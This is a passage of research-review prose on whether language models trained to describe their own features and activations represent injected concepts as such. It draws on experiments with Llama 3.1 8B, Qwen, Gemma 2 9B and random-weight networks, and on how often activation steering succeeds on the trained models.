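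The speed of learning is some evidence that training builds on an existing ability. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% to 89% of its final performance at describing its own features and activations, compared with 24% to 66% for Qwen. But Llama's later layers already use vectors of this kind to produce language, so it has less to learn than Qwen. It could have this advantage without ever representing its own states as such.

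Fonseca Rivera and Africa looked for the origin of the ability inside Gemma 2 9B. After an injection, the change in the activation gradually turns towards a direction that is similar for all concepts, and this direction triggers the report. A simple linear formula predicts the result of this turning nearly as well in the original model (a cosine similarity of 0.79) as in the trained one (0.83). However, the change it predicts for the original model doesn't trigger a report in the trained one. They conclude that training redirects an existing process towards a new output. This process may only be the ordinary way a change in one layer spreads through later ones. Rubin and colleagues found that even networks with random weights preserve traces of an injection.

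By Singh and colleagues' standard, a state that represents an injection as an injection should affect more than the model's report of it. But steering worked more often on the models trained to detect it. Nobody had trained them to resist steering, so this doesn't prove that they lack such a state, but it suggests that they had learned to report the injection and little else.
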